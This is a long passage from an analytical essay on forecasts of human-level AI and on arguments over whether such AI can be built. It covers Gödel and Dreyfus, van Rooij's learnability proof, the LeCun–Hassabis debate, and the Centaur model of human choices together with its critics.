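| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

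This is impressive on benchmarks, particularly FrontierMath, where the score had to rise twentyfold. Some of the starting figures were slightly out of date, and OpenAI's o3 had raised three of them by the time many people answered. The median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The old starting point explains some of that gap, but Epoch AI calculates that even someone who tripled the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have reached only $19.2 billion. The 421 forecasters came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and most people would call the group overexcited, yet it underestimated how much customers would pay.

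The forecasters' good record on benchmarks doesn't mean their date for HLMI is probably right. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 no better than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when HLMI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who was first author on *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree in this way.

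### November 2026

The biggest change since the panel's survey came from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. On 5 November they published an estimate that AI development there is going about twice as fast as in earlier years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. They would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guess that AI's own help accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If a doubling is split in that proportion, AI's help alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8).

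Five days later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. The milestone they watch most closely is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than compete without AI against automated ones. They all now expect it in 2027. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and that Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

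These forecasters have changed their minds. While they were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the point at which AI begins to improve itself explosively slipped from 2027 to 2028, and others on the team had later dates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestones differ, so these dates don't form a single trend. Honest forecasters should also revise in both directions as evidence comes in, but those whose dates shift by years within twelve months can't have had much evidence for them.

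The new evidence is hard to check. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, on the grounds that it would help competitors, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. One of the company's founders, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI is speeding up its research and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the more alarmed, says that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, of better quality. (She came third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters.)

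Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises the objection most relevant to AI matching an average human. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and he still treats them as evidence about how quickly AI can automate AI research. But they leave open whether an automated researcher would soon become good at everything else. People who expect a long wait usually say that this step will be slow because it needs data from outside AI research, which nobody can produce by running more code. METR's report gives no reason to abandon that view to anyone who held it before 5 November. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration could slow down when the supply of chips does.

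Zvi thinks the updates go in the right direction. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that people have changed their forecasts because of a report that mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If the report contained little news, forecasters who had been paying attention should barely have changed their estimates.

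METR's findings make an earlier date more likely for the clerk's desk work. Much of the remaining gap between the best models and a median adult at a computer comes from research problems, such as how to store new memories, and faster research should help solve them. The effect is weaker for the stockroom, because even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for robots to handle physical objects in experiments. A forecaster who accepts all of METR's report could reasonably move the date for a match in office work several years earlier, and the date for the full match, including physical work, by much less.

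Lifland and colleagues' forecast will be the first of these to be tested. They will have been wrong about the milestone they were most confident about if Anthropic still depends on its human researchers in January 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development. The expert panel's forecasts will take longer to test.

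## Whether general human competence can be built

Every forecast of human-level AI assumes that people can build it. That could be wrong, either because no computer, however large, could do what a person does, or because finding the right program would take more data and computing power than anyone will ever have. It is also possible that people can build it, but not with the methods AI companies use now. Someone who calls language models a dead end may still be certain that machines will match people one day. Showing that the brain is a kind of computer would not help an engineer estimate how long it will take to build another.

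### The brain as a physical system

The usual argument that human-level AI is possible in principle has three premises:

1. A person's thinking is the work of her brain and body, which obey the laws of physics.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can calculate what those laws imply for a brain, as precisely as its behaviour requires.
3. A computer that did this, with the same signals coming in from the senses and going out to the muscles, would behave as the brain does.

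If all three premises are true, some possible computer can do whatever a person can do. The second can be true even if a simulation can't predict what a particular person will say. Tiny differences in a brain can grow, so a simulated clerk might soon choose different words from the real clerk, but the real clerk might also have chosen different words on another day. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will reject the first premise. Searle, who devised the Chinese Room argument, could accept all three and still deny that the computer understands anything, because his objection isn't about what it can do.

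The philosopher J. R. Lucas attacked the second premise in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the attack in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns any set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that never leads to a contradiction. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, usually called G, that is true exactly when the rules can't prove it. If the rules could prove G, they would lead to a contradiction, so they can't prove it, and G is true.

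A machine that works by those rules will never prove G, yet a mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mathematician isn't that machine. Since he could repeat the argument for any other machine, he concluded that she isn't a machine at all. Penrose proposed that the brain uses a physical process that no computer could calculate, involving gravity and quantum states inside nerve cells. Few physicists or neuroscientists have accepted his proposal.

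The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the rules are free of contradiction, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. She may have good reason to think so for a simple system. But the rules that describe her own brain would be very long, she has never seen them, and people often believe contradictory things. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did, and this doesn't make his mind inferior to theirs.

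The objection matters even less for the average human. Most adults couldn't follow Gödel's proof, so a machine could match them without seeing that G is true. Penrose thinks everyday thought relies on the same non-computable understanding, but Gödel's theorem gives no evidence for that.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed in a 1965 paper for RAND, and later in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that skilled people don't work by applying rules to facts. A clerk at a builders' merchant can hear that a customer who says "fine" is annoyed, but she can't say how she knows. If she tried to write down a rule, it would need exceptions for bad phone lines and for customers who always sound like that, and then more rules about when the exceptions apply. Dreyfus thought people can pick up on such things because they have bodies and needs and grew up among other people.

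Turing had answered a version of this argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, which people can follow deliberately, from laws of behaviour, such as a man squeaking when pinched, which hold whether people know them or not. The clerk's inability to state her rules shows that she isn't consciously following any, but her behaviour may still obey laws. Neural networks have since made Turing's reply practical, because engineers can build them without writing the rules down.

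Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, since programs built from hand-written facts and rules never acquired common sense. He conceded that neural networks avoid this objection, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared people's bodies and needs. The in-principle argument can't answer this doubt, which is about whether a machine can learn human skills in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. It then quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, to make the point that something possible in principle may still be impossible to build in practice.

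### A proof about learning

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Her data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

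Ingenia receives pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, drawn at random from a distribution D. The situations are strings of *n* binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ counts as human-like in situation *s*. She has to find a program A, no longer than her computer can store, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour blindly, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, blind picking succeeds 20% of the time. If the margin is 1/n and situations are 100 digits long, a program that succeeds 21%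 of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

The proof shows that this modest task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. Suppose the best method takes 2ⁿ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. It finishes in a thousandth of a second for n = 20, but takes 37 years for n = 60 and 40 trillion years for n = 100. A method that needed n³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second even for n = 100. A computer a million times faster would let Ingenia add only 20 digits to the input in the same time. Even 100 digits are only enough to describe a black-and-white picture ten dots wide and ten high.

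(Strictly speaking, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have defeated everyone so far. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.)

Van Rooij and colleagues get their result by connecting Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

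Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on 10,000 new strings. Coin-tossing would get about 5,000 labels right, give or take 100. If the program got 5,600 right, that would beat chance, so the labels must be the predictable kind. If the best program from many attempts got only 5,030, they almost certainly aren't. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

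From this they conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until somebody tests it properly. They argue that dividing the work doesn't help, because if engineers could quickly build models of language, planning and perception, and quickly join them, they would have the fast method that the proof rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues aim the result at people who say that human-level AI is inevitable, and point out that such people would need a workable procedure for building it, which nobody has shown they have.

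### Whose behaviour the proof is about

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found a gap in the argument. Ingenia's problem is introduced with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A learning method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then no contradiction follows. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

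Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. This is similar to proving that no method can quickly solve every possible problem of some kind, and then concluding that a particular one can't be solved.

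Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, people mostly write grammatical sentences, and photographs have edges and surfaces. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were built to detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. According to Guerzhoy, a proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to define that behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes learning it feasible.

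Van Rooij and colleagues consider only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, a limit van Rooij has pointed out. But this limit excludes very little. It allows data in which each "behaviour" is the output of a scrambling code like those that protect passwords. A computer can easily produce such data, but no learner could predict them, and no clerk behaves that way.

They could give a better answer by drawing on their view that human thinking is open-ended and can deal with new problems of any kind. People with pencil and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including a scrambling code, so perhaps some of the unlearnable data really are human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would have to write down the intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps. If someone deliberately leaves them out,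 the learner's failure isn't very interesting, since nobody could predict messages encrypted with a secret key either.

This reply seems right, and there is also direct evidence against applying the theorem to present AI, which van Rooij and colleagues say fails to meet even Ingenia's low standard. Suppose that a language model picks the next word of a letter from a vocabulary of 50,000, of which 1,000 would be acceptable. Picking at random would succeed 2% of the time, and current models succeed nearly always. The theorem does concern what happens as situations get longer and more complicated, but it doesn't establish how long they must be before the computation becomes infeasible, and human lives contain only situations of limited length.

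Children learn to behave like people within a few years and from limited experience, which is evidence that such learning is feasible for at least some learners. But evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, giving them an excellent inductive bias, and engineers may never find one as good. Guerzhoy acknowledges this possibility. His objection rebuts a claimed proof that human-level AI is impossible, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it can be built.

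### Whether people are general

The open-endedness that van Rooij and colleagues rely on is in dispute. In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

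LeCun had held this view for years. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes LeCun's thought experiment about the million or so nerve fibres that lead from each eye to the brain. In it, a surgeon cuts the fibres and reconnects them in a scrambled but fixed order. All the information still arrives, so a learner with no expectations about which fibres belong together could learn to see as well as before. LeCun is sure that a person couldn't, even after an operation in infancy, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture.

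In the exchange with Hassabis, LeCun added a calculation that treats each fibre as on or off, and a visual task as a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible pattern. With three fibres there are 2³, or 8, patterns and 2⁸, or 256, different rules. With a million fibres, the number of patterns has 301,030 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the power of the number of patterns. He assumed that the brain has 100 trillion connections with 32 binary digits each, so it can be set up in at most 2 to the power of 3.2 million billion ways. The brain can therefore carry out only a tiny fraction of the rules.

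The arithmetic is correct, but it implies that any machine that could be built would be specialised too. Almost all of those rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argue that the laws of physics favour exceptionally simple patterns, and that neural networks succeed because they suit such patterns. A system that can learn only a tiny fraction of the rules may therefore be able to learn nearly everything worth knowing.

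Hassabis argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, although any finite system has to specialise somewhat. He was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and airliners. LeCun agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper can compute anything, but said she would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. LeCun thought they mostly disagreed about vocabulary.

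Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet if time and memory are unlimited. A 1982 home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, including any learning program, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. LeCun's standard is too hard because nothing finite could meet it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, had already distinguished generality from universality in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He uses "generality" for the ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks anywhere within human experience. "Universality" would extend this ability to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. People don't have universality. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

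If people have general intelligence, then "general" has to mean that they can learn a wide range of the tasks that come up in human life, including ones nobody prepared them for, with roughly the time and experience that people have. Yampolskiy reserves the word for a system that can learn anything any other system can learn. He concludes that people aren't general intelligences and that a machine limited to human abilities wouldn't be AGI.

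LeCun's view that people are specialised makes the intractability proof less convincing, because a specialised creature behaves in more restricted ways, which leaves a learner less to discover. He says there "may be such a thing as human-level AI", a remark Yampolskiy quotes at the head of his paper, but he objects to how companies are trying to build it.

### The case against language models

Many researchers shared his doubts in a survey published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up means making the same kind of model bigger and training it with more data and computing power. Someone who gave this answer could still expect AGI soon by another route,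 as many of the researchers in the Cybernews poll seem to.

One of LeCun's reasons for doubt is that text captures little of the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through her optic nerves, at about two megabytes a second. The text used to train a large language model comes to about the same amount. He infers that children learn how the world works mainly by watching it. But people born blind grow up to think as well as anyone else, which makes the comparison less persuasive.

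Another reason is that a language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and may make a mistake at each. If one token in a thousand were a mistake that later tokens couldn't correct, a 5,000-token answer would be free of such mistakes less than 1% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). LeCun also thinks planning requires a model that predicts the results of its actions in the world, not just the next word. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to build such models, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

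Gary Marcus thinks the benefits of scaling have already started to fade. In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more data and computing, are observations like Moore's law and can stop holding in the same way. He cited Meta's Llama 4, which had disappointed people, and GPT-5, which he found "just okay". He also said that models often fail on material unlike their training data, a problem he has written about since 1998. Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the classic argument for relying on computing power, has since praised Marcus for pointing out the limits of language models.

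Marcus wants systems with different parts for different jobs, because he thinks the mind is built that way, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI is betting on a single model for everything. This disagreement matters more for what an AI that matched a person would reveal about people than for whether such an AI can be built. Ten specialised programs that together did everything the clerk does would match the clerk's abilities as well as one enormous network would.

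### What happened in 2026

Earlier in 2026, Brockman told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, according to R&D World. It isn't clear what the percentage measures. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, although it would still be much better at some than others.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, offer a more careful case for continued progress. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, so they aren't neutral either. Over the past decade, they estimate, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on it 2.5 times, and the efficiency of the algorithms 3 times. Multiplying these gives

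1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. If this went on until the end of the decade, AI developers would have the equivalent of about a thousand times as much computing power as now.

This measures the inputs to AI rather than its abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold annual growth produces only one step a year. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can know how ability will increase with computing, and that present methods may reach their limits by 2030. They think a shortage of good training data, an obstacle sceptics often cite, may not matter much, because models can learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

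They also list what AI systems have recently done. Besides the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the list includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and nearly a thousand security holes that AI found in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for. It also includes proposed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain problems have no quick solution. (Even if one of these is correct, the weaker conjecture behind van Rooij and colleagues' proof could still be true.)

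Some sceptical predictions have clearly failed. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves with it, because he thought no text explained this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

The argument that AI will fail at long tasks because its mistakes accumulate has also done badly. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI translation of Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, that is five million tokens. If one token in a million were an uncorrectable mistake, a job of that length would succeed less than 1% of the time. But mistakes needn't be permanent, because an agent can run the code, see that it fails and correct it.

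Marcus's claim that progress was fading looked plausible in October 2025, but it no longer does, because Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with the same software around it. He can still argue that more data and bigger models didn't produce this gain on their own, since companies now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, let them reason at length before answering, and give them tools. That is a fair point about the word "scaling", but it doesn't support the expectation that progress would stop. The benchmark's games were unfamiliar to Astra, so its success also counts against the strongest form of his complaint about how models handle new situations.

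Other doubts have held up better. Models still make things up and need far more training material than a child, and no test has shown that they can remember what they learn on the job without notes. LeCun's doubts about physical skill have also held up. These are serious gaps in a machine meant to replace a clerk, but none of them proves that such a machine can't be built.

The AAAI majority's prediction is harder to judge, because the survey didn't define which changes would make an approach no longer "current". A system might match the median adult in 2028 by using a method of long-term learning that nobody had in 2025. The 76% would then have been right about scaling, but it would have been a mistake to infer a long wait from their answer.

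## What a match would show about how people think

If a machine did match the median adult, researchers could study it in ways they can't study a person. They could record every number inside it, switch a part off and on again, or have it repeat the same morning's office work a thousand times with one invoice changed. They might hope to learn how people think, but they would have to infer from the machine's humanlike behavior that human minds work the same way it does.

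Written out, the inference has two premises:

1. If people think the way the machine does, the machine will behave as people do.
2. The machine behaves as people do.

If a machine's behaviour matched people's, it wouldn't follow that people think the way the machine does. Drawing that conclusion would be a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. If a clerk has gone home, her chair is empty, but an empty chair doesn't prove that she has gone home, because she may be in the stockroom. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin translated published claims about neural networks into formal logic. They found researchers making this mistake when they concluded that a network does a task as the brain does because its output resembles people's behaviour or brain activity.

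An AI that matched an average human might still think differently from people, because different mechanisms can do the same job. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch can show the same time, but taking the watch apart would not show that the clock uses a pendulum.

The reverse inference is valid. If the first premise is true and the machine doesn't behave as people do, then people don't think the way it does. In practice, researchers seldom give up a favoured model so easily, because the test may have handicapped it in some unrelated way.

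Scientists often infer causes from effects, which works when rival causes would have had different effects. A child who carries digits, a pocket calculator and a language model that turns numbers on a helix all give the same correct sums, so correct sums don't show which method was used. An answer that is exactly 100 too low is some evidence of a forgotten carry. The value of a match depends on how many rival mechanisms it rules out. Behavioural similarity alone can therefore give some insight into a model's underlying processes, if other processes would be unlikely to produce it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go a little too far when they say that it gives no insight into whether those processes support things like judgement and error correction.

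### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also goes through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Strong equivalence is a mechanism match at the level of the program, so it doesn't require brain cells. A stricter standard has no obvious stopping point. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener wrote in 1945 that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat," a line Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) quote in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*.

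Response times can help distinguish the two kinds of equivalence. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people between one and six digits, then another digit, and asked whether it had been in the list. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 thousandths of a second to the response time, as though people checked the items one by one. A machine that compared all the items at once at full speed would show no such increase. But James Townsend later proved that a simultaneous search can slow down in the same way if the items share a fixed amount of processing power, so even matching times don't identify a single mechanism.

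Learning curves have a similar weakness. Many English-speaking children first say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland reproduced this dip in accuracy with a small neural network that contained no explicit rule for the past tense. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the dip came from the training schedule. The network had practised on ten common verbs and then suddenly received 410 more, most of them regular, and children's vocabularies don't grow like that.

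The effects of damage are harder to imitate than normal performance. A brain injury can take away someone's language but leave their arithmetic intact. Researchers could disable parts of a machine one at a time to see whether the same thing happens. If they could never remove one ability without the other, the machine would be organised differently from a person, however well it talked and added when intact.

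Da Pelo and colleagues propose combining such evidence into one score for how plausible a system is as a model of human thinking. A quarter of the score depends on the system's range of abilities and another quarter on its performance, including human-like errors and response times. The other half depends on whether the system contains the mechanisms that cognitive theories describe. A machine that matched a person's abilities, mistakes and speed but had none of those mechanisms would score about 0.5 out of 1.

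That is a reasonable way to check a machine against a theory, but it is less useful for improving the theory. If psychologists are wrong about how people remember, a machine that remembers as people do will lose points for not matching their theory.

### A model of ten million choices

The most ambitious attempt to match people in psychology experiments is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote as text 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses between two slot machines, sees how many points she has won, and chooses again. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment. They left the original network unchanged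 and trained only a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as the network already had.

They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, the model had given some probability p to what the person actually did, and its score was

−ln(p)

averaged over all choices, where ln is the natural logarithm and a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. Turned back into typical probabilities, these are 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

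Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments that weren't in the training data. The table converts their scores in the same way.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three options, not two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logic questions) | 19% | 15% | None |

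Centaur did well with the new story and the third option. In the last row it beat Llama but may not have beaten chance, so beating Llama isn't always strong evidence that a model predicts people well. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which offers five answers to each question. If the experiment kept that format, giving every answer a 20% chance would have predicted people's choices slightly better than Centaur did. Centaur did better than chance on other unfamiliar experiments, so this result doesn't show that it can't generalise.

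*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports evidence from nearly four million response times. People tended to respond slowly where Centaur was uncertain. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times, against 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using that of the psychologists' models. (All three figures include differences between people and experiments that the statistical models fitted separately.) This counts in Centaur's favour, but the network does about as much calculation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so it can predict that a person will hesitate without reproducing the process that slows them down.

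Binz and colleagues compared the models with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, the game behind the spaceship and magic-carpet stories. The participants saw either the magic-carpet version or an abstract one, neither of which was in Centaur's training data. The researchers looked for a formula that would predict the activity in each brain region from the numbers inside each model. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's, though nobody had trained it on brain data. In a second comparison, with five people who read simple sentences, the gain was tiny (0.007 on a correlation, which can run up to 1) and only just statistically significant. The researchers ran that comparison mainly to check that the extra training hadn't made the predictions worse.

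Such correlations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Anything that plays the game well has to register whether its last choice won a reward, so a brain and a network could both contain that information but use it quite differently. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models not trained on these experiments can also show high similarity to brain activity.

### What Centaur's critics found

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, then the other does for the next 50. A player picks the first machine for 55 rounds and then changes to the second. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be wrong once in 99 predictions, but if it plays the game itself, it will never change machines.

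In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play such games on its own. In the game with the switch, it reversed its preference only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama came closer to changing as it should, although it had been worse at predicting the choices in this test, which came from a simple learning formula rather than real people. The card-sorting game with a changing rule was not in Centaur's training data, and Centaur made many more mistakes in it than people did.

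The *Nature* paper reported success in a game of this kind, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked instead at how often it picked the better machine as the rounds went by, and didn't find the human pattern. The two groups disagree about exploration, but their findings on results are compatible, because a player can match people's points without playing the way they do.

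Others doubted that Centaur understands the experiments at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks where Centaur had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two, it did so even when given only a list of past key presses.

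Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. That fits the key-press result, since people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. The other results are less damaging. A human psychologist reading a transcript without the instructions could often guess the game from the choices and points, and would ignore an order to answer J if the player was plainly ignoring it. Centaur also does use the instructions, since it did significantly better with the original ones than with any of the altered versions.

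Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether the special training was needed. They gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and measured how well they predicted a person's choices. Some did about as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. The test used only 300 decisions, so it could easily have missed a difference. But if the result holds up, Centaur's fit on this task is no evidence that training on ten million choices taught it something distinctively human.

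The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues made the broadest attack in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They praise the collection of experiments but say that nobody has severely tested the model and that it lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking. It recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, according to a report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Bowers and his colleagues add that even a perfect mimic might explain nothing. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr and colleagues similarly call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and suspect that it would fit almost any data with regular patterns.

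Binz and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They reported one test in which Centaur, like the human participants, was good at predicting people and bad at predicting an artificial player. This partly answers Orr and colleagues, but a better test would be to train the same network on the choices of artificial players and see whether it fitted them just as well. Binz and colleagues also accept that their data leave out experiments that can't be put into words and come mostly from Western, educated people, and they say the next step is to turn the model into a theory. They had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

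The researchers' best reply to the charge that Centaur explains nothing is an example in their paper. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted people's choices better than the older theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that combined the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur.

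The revised rule helps us understand how people choose, and Centaur helped to find it by showing which choices were predictable but still unexplained. Centaur didn't need to work like a person to do this. A machine that matched people across all of life could help psychologists in the same way, even if they learned nothing from how it worked.

### Similar mistakes and different reasons

Shared mistakes are often better evidence than shared successes. Many people accept the argument "all hammers are tools, some tools are heavy, so some hammers are heavy" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, as is "all hammers are tools, some tools are saws, so some hammers are saws", which has the same form but a false conclusion. When the subject of an argument changes how well people judge its logic, psychologists call it a content effect.

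*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on several kinds of logic problem. Like people, the models did better when the content supported the correct inference. The probabilities the models gave to the answers were also related to how long people took to respond. This match is stronger evidence that the models reason like people than correct answers would be, because a program that applied the rules of logic would answer correctly whatever the content.

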